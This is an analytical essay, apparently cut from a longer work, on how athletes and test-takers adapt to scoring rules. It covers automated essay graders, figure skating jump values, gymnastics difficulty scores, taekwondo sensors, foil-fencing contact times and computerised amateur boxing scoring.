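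Perelman also argues that the detector is unnecessary because nobody can run BABEL in an exam room. He thinks students are more likely to memorise long words and pad their paragraphs, which the detector would almost certainly miss. This is plausible, but he didn't test it on students. The closest evidence he cites is a 2014 ETS study, which replaced 5% of the words in essays with longer and rarer ones and found only a modest gain in score. Perelman objects that this is only ten words in a 200-word essay. A student could change more, but would also have to use the words well enough to satisfy the human rater.

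### How often test-takers game the grader

Evidence from real exams is indirect. Perelman cites ETS research from 2012 which found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human raters did. The researchers suggested that the cause might be coaching schools, which have students memorise long passages to reproduce in the exam. A human rater may notice that such a passage is slightly off topic, but e-rater would still give it credit for grammar and structure.

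If gaming explains the gap, it was common enough to affect a whole country's average. But e-rater is also bad at spotting some mistakes that learners of English make. The classroom version caught only about 40% of errors with articles such as "a" and "the", and Perelman thinks this may account for part of the gap. E-rater would then overrate many of these students even if none had memorised anything. It also gave African American test-takers lower scores than human raters did, so gaps between human and machine scores can arise without gaming.

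Test-takers used similar tricks before machines marked essays. Perelman quotes a 1983 account of placement essays at Brooklyn College, where readers found a whole batch that used the same connecting words in the same order, paragraph by paragraph. The readers recognised that the students had been coached, but Perelman thinks a machine would have rewarded the essays. The account covers only one batch, so it doesn't show how common the practice was.

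A randomised experiment like the one in Kenya could provide better evidence. Examiners could tell half the people taking a practice test which features raise the machine's score, then have human raters mark all the essays without knowing who had been told. The human marks would show how much of any rise in the machine's scores came from better writing. The experiment would measure what students do once they know about these features, but finding out how many already know would take a separate survey.

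Language models have since given students a way to get a good mark without exploiting the grader. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *AI-generated Essays*, had ten models write GRE essays, which human raters and e-rater scored. The best two, Gemini and GPT-4o, averaged 4.78 and 4.67 out of 6. Unlike BABEL's output, these essays may deserve their marks. If a student hands one in as their own work, an accurate score for the essay can still misrepresent the student's writing ability, and adding a human rater does little to help.

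## Points tables in figure skating and gymnastics

In the Kenyan experiment, people followed a scoring rule much more closely once they could read it, and figure skaters can always read theirs. The International Skating Union (ISU) publishes a value for every jump and, after each competition, the judges' marks. Anyone can therefore compare what skaters did before and after a change in the points table, although the ISU usually changes several things at once.

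### How a skating score is built

A singles skater performs a short programme and a longer free skate. *Taste or Strategy?* (2026), a study of bias among skating judges, describes how two panels of officials score both programmes. A technical panel identifies each element, such as a jump or a spin, and flags errors. Its calls determine the element's *base value* in the points table. A separate panel of judges marks how well the skater performed the element, on a scale from −5 to +5 (−3 to +3 before the 2018–19 season). The *grade of execution* is a trimmed mean of these marks, which leaves out the extremes.

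For example, Nathan Chen performed a quadruple Salchow, a jump with four turns in the air, at the Grand Prix Final in December 2019. The ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2019) lists its base value as 9.70, which a 10% bonus for jumping late in the programme raised to 10.67. The nine judges marked its execution 4, 5, 4, 5, 4, 5, 4, 3 and 4. Excluding one of the 5s and the 3, these marks average 4.29. Each step on the scale is worth 10% of the base value before the bonus, so execution added 4.29 × 0.97, or 4.16 points, for a total of 14.83.

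The judges also mark the whole programme out of 10 for qualities such as skating skills, composition and interpretation of the music. In 2018 there were five of these *component marks*, and the ISU multiplied their sum by 1.6 for a woman's free skate and by 2 for a man's. The final score is the technical points plus the component points, minus deductions such as one point for a fall.

### Programmes before the 2018 change

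Until 2018, the 10% bonus applied to every jump in the second half of a programme. The usual justification is that jumping on tired legs is harder. At the Olympics that February, the Russian skater Alina Zagitova put all seven *jumping passes* (single jumps or combinations of jumps in quick succession) of her free skate in the second half. The first half contained only a spin, a step sequence and a choreographic sequence.

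According to the women's result sheet, the ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2018), Zagitova and Evgenia Medvedeva tied in the free skate with 156.65 points each. Zagitova won gold because she had led after the short programme. The bonus was worth 4.61 points to Zagitova and 2.83 to Medvedeva, who had put five passes in the second half. If it had covered only the last three passes, as it did from the next season, the same performances would have put Medvedeva 2.27 points ahead, though Zagitova would have planned a different programme under that rule.

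Zagitova's programme was extreme, but everyone near the top used the bonus to some extent. According to *Balancing act*, by the skating journalist Philip Hersh, three of the other nine women in the Olympic top ten put five of their seven jumping passes in the bonus half, and six put four there. Nine of the top ten men put five of their eight passes there.

Men could gain far more from quadruple jumps, or quads. Chen attempted six in the Olympic free skate, and they supplied 72.41 of the programme's 115.11 base points. In the men's result sheet, also titled ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2018), the top ten's total base values ranged over 42.6 points, from 72.49 to 115.11, while their component points ranged over only 16.7. Yuzuru Hanyu of Japan beat Chen by 9.2 points on components and 4.5 on execution, but Chen won the free skate by 8.9 because his base value was 22.6 points higher.

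A quad could be worth trying even if the skater fell. Hanyu's teammate Shoma Uno fell on a quad loop and got 8.00 points for it, or 7.00 after the deduction for the fall. Two jumps later, he landed a good triple loop and got 6.30.

### What the ISU changed

Fabio Bianchetti, who chairs the ISU's technical committee for singles and pairs, wanted to restore the balance between athletic and artistic skating and "bring back the popularity" of the sport. From the 2018–19 season, the ISU limited the bonus to the last jumping pass of the short programme and the last three of the free skate. It also cut the base values of all the quads, but reduced most triples only slightly. The quad Lutz, the most valuable jump anyone had landed, fell from 13.6 to 11.5 points. The ISU introduced the wider execution scale at the same time, with each step worth 10% of a jump's base value.

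Together, the changes did not simply cut jump scores. The table compares a quad Lutz with a triple Lutz under both sets of rules, leaving out the bonus for late jumps. The scores for a fall are for a fully rotated jump and include the one-point deduction.

| Result | 2017–18 | 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Quad Lutz, top marks | 16.60 | 17.25 |
| Quad Lutz, neutral marks | 13.60 | 11.50 |
| Quad Lutz with a fall, lowest marks | 8.60 | 4.75 |
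| Triple Lutz, top marks | 8.10 | 8.85 |
| Triple Lutz, neutral marks | 6.00 | 5.90 |

Under the old rules, a fall on a quad Lutz earned more than the best possible triple Lutz, so a skater who could complete the four turns would score more by attempting the quad. The new rules greatly reduced the score for bad quads but barely changed it for good ones, and a perfect quad Lutz became worth slightly more. A skater who would get neutral marks for landing either jump now gains on average from attempting the quad only if they land it at least 17% of the time. The threshold is 61% for a skater who can count on top marks for the triple but only neutral marks for the quad.

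Alexander Lakernik, an ISU vice-president, told Hersh that the penalty for a fall would be milder than this. Judges were supposed to start from the mark the jump deserved before the fall and then subtract five. They don't seem to have always done this. At the World Championships in March 2021, seven of the nine judges gave −5 to a failed quad Salchow by Alexandra Trusova, and the other two gave −4 (*Judges Details per Skater*, 2021).

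Several other changes took effect at the same time, which makes it harder to say what caused any difference in the programmes. The men's free skate became 30 seconds shorter and lost one of its eight jumping passes. Skaters could repeat only one kind of quad in a free skate instead of two. Rocker Skating's *Opining on 57th ISU Congress* describes new limits on the component marks of skaters with more than one fall or serious error. IFS Magazine's *New Season New Rules* reports that a jump had to meet five of six listed criteria to earn a +5, so judges had new instructions as well as a new scale.

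### How skaters rearranged their programmes

The result sheets allow a small comparison of the same skaters before and after the change. Chen's later figures come from the 2019 Grand Prix Final, and Boyang Jin's from the ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2019) for the Cup of China. Zagitova's come from her jump order at the 2019 World Championships, as reported in FTA Sport's *Alina Zagitova (RUS) cruises to Ladies gold in Saitama*, with full credit assumed for every jump.

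| Skater | Bonus passes, 2018 Olympics | Points from bonus | Bonus passes, 2019 | Points from bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alina Zagitova | 7 of 7 | 4.61 | 3 of 7 | 2.44 |
| Nathan Chen | 5 of 8 | 5.41 | 3 of 7 | 2.93 |
| Boyang Jin | 5 of 8 | 4.60 | 3 of 7 | 2.34 |

The rule allowed no more than three passes, so the drop to three is not evidence of how skaters behaved, but they could choose which jumps to put last. Zagitova's final three passes at the Olympics were among her easier ones and would have earned a bonus of only 1.29 points under the new table. By 2019 she had moved two difficult combinations into the last three places and nearly doubled that bonus. The best possible order of the same jumps would have earned 2.92.

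Chen responded less to the bonus for late jumps and did the three most valuable jumping passes first, while fresh. Saving them for the end would have raised the bonus from 2.93 points to 4.10, but Chen could easily lose more than the extra 1.17 points by making a mistake on one of those jumps.

Chen went from six quads at the Olympics to five in 2019, and the change in the repetition rule accounts for the whole reduction. Under the old rule, a skater with $k$ kinds of quad could perform up to $k+2$ quads, provided that $k$ was at least two. Under the new rule the maximum is $k+1$. Chen used the same four kinds on both occasions, so the maximum fell from six to five. Because quads lost value at the same time, the reduction could be mistaken for a response to their lower value, which apparently made no difference to how many Chen attempted.

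Chen did not lose many points either. His jumps earned 106.68 points in the Olympic free skate and 105.37 in the 2019 one, which had one fewer jumping pass. Execution contributed 7.67 points of the first total and 24.14 of the second. Part of this increase must have come from better jumping, since Chen had nearly failed one quad flip at the Olympics. But the wider scale also let good jumps earn more points for execution. Chen got 15.17 for a quad Lutz in 2018 and 15.77 for one in 2019, although its base value was 2.1 points lower in 2019.

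Among women, difficulty rose sharply after the cut. Trusova attempted four quads at the Rostelecom Cup in November 2019 and five at the 2021 World Championships. At the 2019 Grand Prix Final, she earned 96.80 technical points in the free skate, with a one-point deduction, according to the ISU's *Ladies* free-skating table. Bradie Tennell of the United States had no deductions and earned 71.65 technical points, and her component points were only 2.4 higher than Trusova's. Zagitova, the 2018 Olympic champion, came last of the six skaters with 57.84 technical points.

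The cut was too small to prevent this, since it only lowered the value of a quad Lutz from 2.3 to 1.9 times that of a triple Lutz. These skaters also belonged to a new generation that had trained for quads for years, so their programmes in 2019 may partly reflect the incentives of the old table. A comparison over one or two seasons can detect a change in the order of jumps, which skaters can learn in weeks, but it is too short to detect a change in which jumps children learn.

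### The price of a quad Lutz

In May 2020 the ISU announced a further cut to the quad Lutz, from 11.5 to 11.0 points, and an increase for the quad loop, from 10.5 to 11.0, so that both would match the quad flip. NBC Sports calculated that with these values Alena Kostornaia, who did no quads, would have won the previous Russian championship instead of Anna Shcherbakova, who did two excellent quad Lutzes. The coach Tom Zakrajsek saw the change as a reaction to the dominance of Chen and the Russian women.

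Bianchetti's explanation was that the difficulty of these jumps depends mainly on the skater's body, and that the loop is probably the hardest. By then, 13 men had landed a clean quad Lutz in major international competitions since 2010, six had landed a quad flip and five a quad loop. These counts support Bianchetti only weakly, because the Lutz had been worth the most and so more skaters had reason to learn it. If the ISU sets values according to how many people land a jump, it is partly measuring the effect of its own earlier values. Perdomo and colleagues studied this circularity in refitted models.

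The new values were meant for the 2020–21 season, but they were not in force at its World Championships, where Trusova's quad Lutz still had a base value of 11.5. The ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* for a later free skate by Vincent Zhou also give 11.5. A more recent table of jump values, in *Comparisons of angular momentum at takeoff in six types of jumps*, lists the quad loop at 10.5, its value before the announcement. The quad Lutz's base value did fall from 13.6 to 11.5, but the step to 11.0 cannot be treated as a third stage of the experiment, because skaters did not compete under it that season.

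### Fifteen years of harder jumps

Longer-term studies show programmes getting steadily harder. Rauer, Pape and colleagues (2022), in *Figure skating*, counted the jumps of the top five men and women at each World and European Championships from 2005 to 2019. The average number of quads in a man's free skate or competition total rose from less than one to more than three. At the World Championships, the average grew by 0.03 a year up to 2011 and by 0.44 a year afterwards. Women's quads first appeared in 2019.

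Rauer and colleagues mainly attribute the increase in complex jumps to rule changes that made them more rewarding. They also mention better boots, training and ice, but their data can't separate these causes. The data begin in 2005, because the ISU had just introduced its current scoring system, and include only one World Championships after the 2018 change. There is therefore no earlier period to compare with, and no group of skaters continued under the old system. The counts exclude falls and under-rotated jumps, so they measure what skaters could land, not how much they were willing to risk.

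Stehlin, Klingebiel and colleagues (2025), in *Jumping Performance Development in Junior Single Figure Skating at International Championships*, did the same for juniors. They used the top five skaters at the Junior World Championships and Junior Grand Prix Finals from 2005 to 2020, with 160 results each for women and men. Double jumps declined faster after 2012 than before in all four events. Quads were almost absent before 2012, but afterwards the average number at the Junior World Championships grew by 0.19 a year for men and 0.13 for women.

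The statistical tests for quads are hard to interpret. The p-values for the change in trend lie between 0.92 and 1, apparently because the researchers tested for a change in the opposite direction. The rise is visible in every event, but the researchers divided the data at 2012, so the study doesn't test the effect of the 2018 rules specifically.

The average age of successful juniors also fell between the 2000s and the 2010s, from 15.4 to 14.4 for women and from 17.3 to 16.5 for men. Jumps with more turns produce harder landings, and Stehlin and colleagues expect more injuries, though they did not measure them. If they are right, competition for points harms the skaters' health, which is one of the attributes that the score leaves out.

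### Is difficulty an exploit or the point of the sport?

Whether any of this counts as gaming depends on what a skating score is supposed to measure. Ted Barton, who helped create the current scoring system, compared quads to "time in the 100 meters". On this view, a skater who learns a new quad has improved just as a sprinter does by running faster, and awarding fewer points for quads makes the score less accurate. Alex Ouriashev, who worked with Uno, compared quads to the diamonds in a ring, which are what people look at.

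Others think the jumps crowd out the rest of the performance. Zhou, who had tried six quads in one free skate, said that being able to repeat two kinds of quad, and so fit in six or more, "pretty much completely destroys the program", then added that "destroy" might be too strong. Quads need speed and a long approach, which leaves less time for anything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom described the same multitask problem for teachers.

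It seems wrong to call a landed quad an exploit, because the skater has to complete four turns in the air, and spectators and rivals recognise the skill. The old bonus for jumps in the second half is more doubtful. Moving the same seven jumps there raised Zagitova's score without adding a jump, but performing them tired is a real feat, so her plan was partly gaming and partly improvement. The points for falls are the hardest to defend. People who value difficulty or artistry could both object to a table in which a quad Lutz with a fall scores more than a perfect triple.

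A skater can do part of a jump's rotation on the ice before taking off, which comes close to cheating because it leaves less to complete in the air. According to NBC Sports, the ISU announced a crackdown on such jumps in 2020, along with its changes to the quads.

The dispute lacks a separate measure of artistry. Component marks come from the same judges who have just watched the jumps, and the ISU also changed the instructions for these marks in 2018. A better test would be to have people who don't know the scores or the rules rate recordings of programmes from both periods. They might find that quality rose after 2018, as Bianchetti hoped, but the result sheets alone can't show whether it did.

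### Six jumps instead of seven

The ISU went further for the 2026–27 season, reducing the free skate from seven jumping passes to six, as it confirmed at its congress in June (ISU, 2026). Slater (2026) gives the details in *ISU Congress 2026*. One of the six must be an Axel, the only jump that starts forwards. The Euler, a one-turn jump that links others in a combination, no longer counts as a jump element. The ISU also added a choreographic spin with few requirements to give skaters more creative freedom.

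The three medallists at the 2026 men's World Championships all opposed changes that reduce the weight of jumps. Hersh (2026), in *Top skaters, dismayed by proposed rules changes, ask international federation to hear their voices*, reports that Ilia Malinin, the champion, thought the changes would detract from the level of competition that skaters had developed. Yuma Kagiyama, whom Hersh describes as better known for subtle skating than for jumps, agreed. The medallists were also reacting to a more radical proposal for a free programme with no jumps, which the ISU has apparently put off until after the 2030 Olympics.

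Quads could matter as much or more with fewer passes. The new rules also reduce the number of combinations from three to two. If Chen had faced them in 2019, the natural pass to drop would have been the triple Lutz and triple toe loop combination, leaving five quads in six passes instead of five in seven. Jumps would contribute fewer points, but a larger share of those points would come from quads. Hersh reports that many people expect skaters to use the free half-minute mostly for rest, which would make the remaining quads easier. Anyone can test both predictions with results from 2026–27 by counting the quads per pass and comparing the execution marks for late jumps with those from the season before.

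### Gymnastics and the open-ended score

After judging errors at the 2004 Olympics, the International Gymnastics Federation introduced a scoring system in 2006 that removed the upper limit on difficulty scores. *Computerised Gymnastics Judging Scoring System Implementation*, by Allen, Fenton and Parry, describes the usual panel, in which two judges calculate the difficulty score and five others assess execution. A gymnast can appeal against the difficulty score but not the execution score.

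If difficulty credit has a maximum, a gymnast who already earns full credit gains nothing from a harder routine, whereas without a maximum the next skill always earns more. One coach and judge told Allen and colleagues that nobody was doing quadruple twists on the floor ten years earlier. This fits the incentive, but skills were advancing before 2006 too, and an interview cannot show how much faster they have advanced since.

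The federation can still limit risk by giving a dangerous skill a low difficulty value. In 2019 it assigned 0.8 to Simone Biles's new beam dismount, a double somersault with two twists. Biles publicly objected that this was too low, and the federation replied that it considered gymnasts' safety as well as difficulty, mentioning the danger of landing on the neck. The low value was therefore a deliberate choice rather than a misjudgment of the skill's difficulty, like the school board's decision to reduce the weight on essay length to spare students from padding. It also has a similar drawback, because the score no longer gives full credit to someone who can do more.

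A low point value deters only athletes who care mainly about points. The quad Axel requires half a turn more than the quad Lutz, but its value of 12.5 is only one point more than the Lutz had at the 2021 World Championships. Nobody had landed a quad Axel in competition until 2022, when a skater did so, presumably as much for the achievement as for the extra point.

### Cameras beside the judges

Both sports now use cameras to measure what judges struggle to see. The International Gymnastics Federation and the technology company Fujitsu began developing a system for gymnastics in 2017. An early version used 3D sensors to support judges on the vault at the 2019 World Championships. It measured the positions and angles of the gymnast's body and compared them with the federation's standards. Fujitsu (2023) announced that a camera-based version was in use on all ten apparatuses at that year's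 World Championships. The system supports the judges' evaluations rather than replacing them.

In skating, the most important measurement is rotation. A jump that is between a quarter and a half turn short loses 20% of its base value, and the judges mark it down as well. The ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2019) for the Rostelecom Cup shows that Trusova earned 3.88 points in November 2019 for an under-rotated quad Salchow that got the lowest execution marks. The technical panel judges rotation quickly and, at the time of the 2020 changes, did so from a single camera angle. The analyst Jackie Wong warned then that these decisions were much less precise than people thought.

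Borderline cases are common. Since the changes announced in 2020, the panel has used a separate flag for jumps that are exactly a quarter turn short, which keep their full base value but get lower execution marks. Bianchetti said that the panel's three members often disagreed about such jumps, and that the decision could be worth five points. In Zhou's later free skate, five of the first six jumping passes included a jump with this flag.

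The ISU has been testing a system in which six cameras around the rink track the rotation, height and length of each jump and the positions in each spin, according to Reuters' *Olympics-Figure Skating turns to AI to tackle judging controversies*. In May 2026, the ISU said in *Balancing Tradition and Innovation* that judges would have the system as a support tool in the 2026–27 season, and that it might later become part of the formal scoring. A separate system at the 2026 Olympics used 14 cameras from Omega, the official timekeeper. Its data went to broadcasters and not to judges, according to Axios' *AI could help judge Olympic figure skating*.

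Colin Smith, the ISU's director general, expects the cameras to free judges to concentrate on artistry. That may happen, but measuring rotation more reliably doesn't make artistry easier to measure, and skaters might put even more effort into the part of the score they can predict. The cameras will detect a jump whose rotation begins on the ice only if the ISU has them measure the take-off as well as the landing.

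There is little evidence so far that athletes have adapted. Allen and colleagues interviewed nine gymnasts, coaches, judges and others about Fujitsu's system, and most did not expect it to change how gymnasts train. Some worried that gymnasts would lose their flair and "become robots", or that richer countries would have better access to the equipment outside competitions. They made these predictions before the system covered every apparatus.

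Fujitsu said that national federations would be able to use its system in training to assess how well gymnasts had mastered each element. The ISU also has a partnership with the maker of a jump tracker for skaters. An athlete who trains with the competition's own measuring system can try a movement hundreds of times and keep the version that it rates best, which no one could do with a panel of judges. This is better coaching if the system measures good form correctly, but if it misses certain faults, athletes can learn to exploit that without realising it.

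## Electronic scoring in taekwondo, fencing and boxing

Judges in skating and gymnastics use cameras only as an aid, but taekwondo uses sensors to score most of the points. The sport's world federation introduced them at its 2009 world championships, and the Olympics followed in 2012. Before that, corner judges pressed a button when they saw a valid kick. Coaches constantly disputed the results, and accusations of match manipulation had become a serious problem by the 1990s.

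### How a kick scores

Competitors wear socks with sensors and an electronic trunk protector. When a sock hits the protector, the system measures the impact $F$ and compares it with a threshold $T$, which depends on sex and weight class. If a trunk kick is worth $p$ points, it earns

$$\text{points} = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } F \ge T \\ 0 & \text{if } F < T \end{cases}$$

A kick that barely reaches the scoring threshold earns as much as one that hits twice as hard. This favours the front leg, which is closer to the opponent. Its kicks are usually weaker, but they arrive sooner and expose the attacker to fewer counterattacks.

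The level of the threshold can change which kick is the better choice, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that a trunk kick is worth two points. A rear-leg kick scores 50% of the time and lets the opponent score two points in return 30% of the time, for an average net gain of 0.4 points. A front-leg kick scores only 40% of the time, but the opponent scores in return only 10% of the time, so the average net gain is 0.6. If officials raised the threshold until rear-leg kicks scored 45% of the time and front-leg kicks 20%, and the opponent's rates stayed the same, the gains would be 0.3 and 0.2, and the rear-leg kick would be the better choice.

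Light kicks to the head score even more points. Moenig (2017), in *Dominant features and negative trends in the current World Taekwondo Federation (WTF) competition system*, traces this to the video reviews that began in 2009. A reviewer can't see how hard a kick landed, so officials told judges to give points for any contact between foot and head. Electronic helmets followed in 2015, with a threshold so low that almost any touch scores.

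### Kicks in the world championship finals

Moenig counted the kicks in four men's finals from the 2007 world championships, which human judges scored, and four from 2015, which used sensors.

| | 2007 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Front-leg kicks per athlete, average (range) | 5.5 (2–11) | 78.75 (26–129) |
| Back-leg kicks per athlete, average (range) | 24.5 (11–40) | 27.1 (5–54) |
| Athletes who used the front leg more | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

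The athlete who used the front leg least in 2015 used it more than twice as often as anyone in 2007. The average for the back leg barely changed, but the 2015 average combines two styles. Three of the finalists threw more than 50 back-leg kicks each, and the other five averaged 12.

Eight athletes a year is a small sample, and Moenig chose finals in similar weight classes that were available in full on YouTube. The counts also include kicks in which the leg never fully extended. By 2015 athletes often held the front leg in the air to block or threaten, and Moenig found it increasingly hard to tell what was a kick. The real increase in attacks may therefore be smaller than the counted increase.

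The federation had also shortened the rounds, shrunk the fighting area, penalised stalling and given more points for head kicks and turning kicks. The stalling penalty could explain why athletes kicked more, but not why they switched to the front leg. The sensors explain that switch better, although the American Steven Lopez was already using front-leg kicks extensively before the electronic protector arrived.

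Athletes also began to score with kicks that judges would probably have ignored. In the "monkey kick", the athlete swings the inside edge of the foot into the opponent's protector. An Iranian finalist used it in 2015, but Moenig did not consider it a kick. Judges in Korea penalised the kick and deducted its points, but under the world federation's rules nobody could overrule the sensors.

### Two sensor systems in one season

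Comparing competing sensor systems used in the same year avoids the problem of rules changing over eight years. Márquez, López-Gullón and colleagues (2022) did this in *Comparison between the KPNP and Daedo Protection Scoring Systems*. They analysed 112 bouts from the later rounds of two 2019 Grand Prix events, 56 from each. One event used KPNP's sensors and the other used Daedo's, and both had the same weight classes.

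Among the 827 scoring kicks, hook kicks and twist kicks, in which the foot swings from the inside outwards, made up a larger share with KPNP than with Daedo, while side kicks made up a larger share among women with Daedo. Women landed more than twice as many scoring kicks with Daedo as with KPNP, while the men's totals were nearly equal. According to Moenig, the twist kick has so little force that it was never considered a scoring technique when human judges scored matches.

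This is better evidence than the 2007 and 2015 finals that the choice of sensor affects which kicks score. But Márquez and colleagues analysed only successful kicks, so athletes may have thrown the same mix of kicks at both events while the two systems registered different ones. The differences in technique were also fairly small overall, and each system was used at only one event.

A much larger set of records gives a similar result for Daedo's output. MASTKD's *2025 WT Scoring Records Across PSS Systems Showed DAEDO Led Output* (2025) covers every round of 23 events and reports that Daedo registered the most body and head kicks of three systems, while the other two relied more on coaches' protests. These totals depend partly on how many rounds each system scored.

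### Is the threshold too low or too high?

Moenig thinks the sensors accept kicks that are too light, but Choi, Oh and Jeon (2021) conclude in *Adequacy of setting standards for kick impact in the Taekwondo electronic scoring system* that most thresholds are too high. They used KPNP's data from 188 matches at the 2018 Asian Games, where the sensors recorded 3,675 impacts to the trunk and 1,464 of them scored.

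The impacts hardly varied with body weight, averaging 18.4 on the system's scale for men under 58 kg and 18.7 for men over 80 kg. The federation nevertheless set higher thresholds for heavier athletes, which makes scoring harder for them. Choi, Oh and Jeon suggest that opponents' movement and blocking may explain why the extra weight doesn't raise the readings.

Their method for finding the right threshold is less convincing. They looked for the level of impact that best separated winners' kicks from losers' kicks, but in every class it classified only 37% to 53% of kicks correctly, roughly as well as guessing. Kicking harder seems to have had little to do with winning, as one would expect if extra force earns no more points, so the winners' kicks are a poor guide to where the threshold should be.

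A laboratory test found that technique, as well as strength, affects the sensor's reading. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Correlation analysis between biomechanical characteristics of lower extremities during front roundhouse kick*, had 15 athletes kick a dummy wearing Daedo's protector. The reading was higher when the supporting knee bent more (correlation 0.57) and lower when the kicking knee produced more torque (−0.31). The second result is shaky. Its p-value of 0.043 roughly matches a calculation that treats all 45 kicks as independent, but each athlete made three of them.

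The disagreement over thresholds is partly about what scoring should achieve. Choi, Oh and Jeon worry that low scores make matches dull, whereas Moenig wants points to go to powerful, skilful kicks. A lower threshold would help raise scores but would probably also reward more weak or unskilful kicks.

### Why coaches still prefer the sensors

The federation's 2016 rules penalised athletes for keeping a leg in the air for more than three seconds to impede an opponent, and gave two points for a trunk kick. Moenig expected that the penalties would decide too many contests, and that the extra point for trunk kicks would make punches even less useful because they earned only one. Kim Sei Hyeok, a former Korean national coach, suggested removing the sensors from the soles of the socks so that pushing kicks would no longer score.

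Márquez and colleagues say that the newer rules, which also give extra points for spinning kicks, have encouraged faster fights and more complex techniques. They can't test this because their data come from a single season. Other research has found more lactate in athletes' blood after fights under the newer rules, which suggests the fights are more intense but not that the kicks are better.

Moenig would prefer to drop the sensors, but accepts that they ended the accusations of manipulation and greatly reduced disputes over scoring. Kicks take 0.12 to 0.31 seconds, so even an honest judge can easily miss one. *An Update on the Rule and Scoring Equipment Modification Issues* (2023) put Moenig's criticisms to coaches in an anonymous survey. Most preferred the sensors to human judging, despite the harm to technique. They also found the rules too complicated, but strongly supported awarding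 different numbers of points for different kicks.

The coaches surveyed included national team coaches and coaches at Korean schools and universities. They know the sport well, but they have spent years learning how to win under the sensors and might be reluctant to start again. Their answer is still hard to dismiss, because a coach can train an athlete to use the front leg but can do nothing about a dishonest judge.

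Moenig sees value in a compromise that uses sensors and corner judges together. If a point needed both, judges could reject a monkey kick but couldn't award a point for a hit the sensors hadn't registered. A biased judge could still refuse to confirm a good kick, so some of the old disputes might return.

### Foil fencing and the flick

Fencing had the opposite problem, because officials thought its electronic scoring equipment accepted a technique that shouldn't count. In foil, a hit is supposed to be a thrust with the point. The tip of the blade is a small button, and pressing it breaks an electrical contact. Until 2004, the scoring box registered a hit if the break lasted just over one millisecond.

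Fencers could meet this requirement with a *flick*, whipping the flexible blade so that it bends and the tip lands on the opponent's shoulder or back. A commission of the International Fencing Federation (FIE) complained that foil fencers sometimes looked as if they were fly fishing. The box also registered some hits where the side of the tip dragged across the rough metallic jacket.

The commission's report, FIE (2003), describes an experiment in which fencers were wired to two scoring boxes at once, one with the usual settings and one with adjustable timing, so the officials could compare how the boxes treated the same hit. Requiring a break of about 15 milliseconds eliminated roughly 60–70% of improper hits. The commission recommended this setting, along with straighter blades and a stiffer tip.

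The report gives no matching figure for proper thrusts that the new setting failed to register. Referees in the trial bouts used the new box's signals, but the experiment was too short to show what fencers would do after months of practice.

The FIE introduced the longer contact time in the 2004–05 season. It also shortened the *blocking time*, the period after one fencer's hit in which the other can still register a hit, from at least 700 milliseconds to 350. Walter Flaschka had predicted in *Future foil* that flicks to the back would decline but those to the chest and shoulder would still work. *Best Effort, Bad Result?*, an article on the website Fencing.net, reported this pattern from early competitions. Fencers now used the flick more in reply to an attack than to start one.

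But some straight thrusts no longer scored, because a hard thrust could bend the blade so quickly that the tip left the target before 15 milliseconds had passed. Fencers learned to make this happen to their opponents by jumping forward into an attack, which bent the attacker's blade faster, or by wearing a hard plastic chest plate, which made the tip bounce. Some put the plate directly under the metallic jacket, and this worked so well that officials at a Junior World Cup banned it between rounds. The fencing master Bernacchi points out in *An Explanation by Maestro Alberto Bernacchi* that softer parts of the body keep the tip in contact for longer.

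At a World Cup in Seoul that season, the semi-finalists and finalists protested by fencing each bout to a score of 1–0. *Protests in Seoul* quotes a letter in which the German federation said that many correct thrusts were going unregistered and blamed insufficient testing. The Italian federation proposed a contact time of 8 to 10 milliseconds. That would probably have registered more hard thrusts but also more flicks, because contact time alone can't separate the two perfectly.

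The FIE kept the longer contact time. Its *Summary of decisions 2005 Congress* (2005) sets the contact time at 14 milliseconds, plus or minus one, and the blocking time at 300 milliseconds. It also requires foil fencers to wear any chest plate beneath their protective underjacket, which puts padding between the plate and the opponent's tip.

The accounts of how fencers adapted come from people at the competitions and include no counts of flicks or failed thrusts before and after the change. They are good evidence that the new exploits existed, but they don't show how often those exploits decided a bout. *Video Review 2005 Paris CIP Foil DVD* notes that the reigning Olympic champion lost before the last 32 at one of the first events with the new timing. One upset could easily be chance, and the shorter blocking time could also have hurt fencers who relied on slow attacks.

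### Counting punches in boxing

Amateur boxing adopted computer scoring to prevent a repeat of the 1988 Olympic final, in which judges gave the gold medal to South Korea's Park Si-hun although Roy Jones Jr. had clearly outboxed him. The system, introduced in 1992, relied on five judges instead of sensors. Each judge pressed a button when they saw a clean punch, and the computer awarded a point if at least three pressed within a second of each other.

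The *measured feature* was therefore a punch that three people could recognise at almost the same moment, regardless of its force. At the 1992 Olympics, two boxers hit their opponents hard enough for the referee to give a standing count but scored no points in the round. The Los Angeles Times' *Barcelona ’92 Olympics* (1992) quotes the American boxer Vernon Forrest, who thought the system favoured fighting from long range. Forrest said "I know what I have to do" after watching a teammate win 21–3 with few apparent clean blows.

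Body punches were especially hard to see. myKhel reported that an official who reviewed a disputed fight at the 2000 Sydney Olympics found that the judges had scored no more than one or two body punches. After computer scoring was introduced, knockouts fell from 6.4% to 2.1% of bouts in tournaments with the same length of round. This fits a move towards lighter punches, but the total share of bouts that ended early didn't change, so referees may instead have been stopping fights sooner.

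The boxing federation, AIBA, revised the system several times. In 2011 it removed the one-second requirement, according to *New AIBA Scoring System*. AIBA's president called the latest version "impossible to manipulate", according to Stabroek News' *Boxing to scrap computerised scoring after London* (2012), but was already planning to abolish it. The AIBA official Tom Virgets said that the computers had changed the sport ("It wasn't boxing. It became fencing.") without correcting the original wrong, according to *With a new scoring system, boxing ready for an Olympic fight* (2016), an Associated Press report in Sports Illustrated.

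In 2013, AIBA switched to the ten-point system used in professional boxing. Each judge gives 10 points to the winner of a round and fewer to the loser, considering technique, tactics and competitiveness as well as good punches. The Washington Examiner's *BC-BOX–AIBA Rule Changes,1st Ld-Writethru, BOX* (2013) reports that AIBA also removed men's head guards that year.

### What boxers did after 2013

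Virgets saw cleaner punching and less holding at the 2016 Olympics. The American heavyweight Cam F. Awesome, whose style relied on light scoring blows, narrowly failed to qualify and lamented the change. The findings of a published match analysis differ from these accounts, which suggest that boxers began to hit harder and more often to the body.

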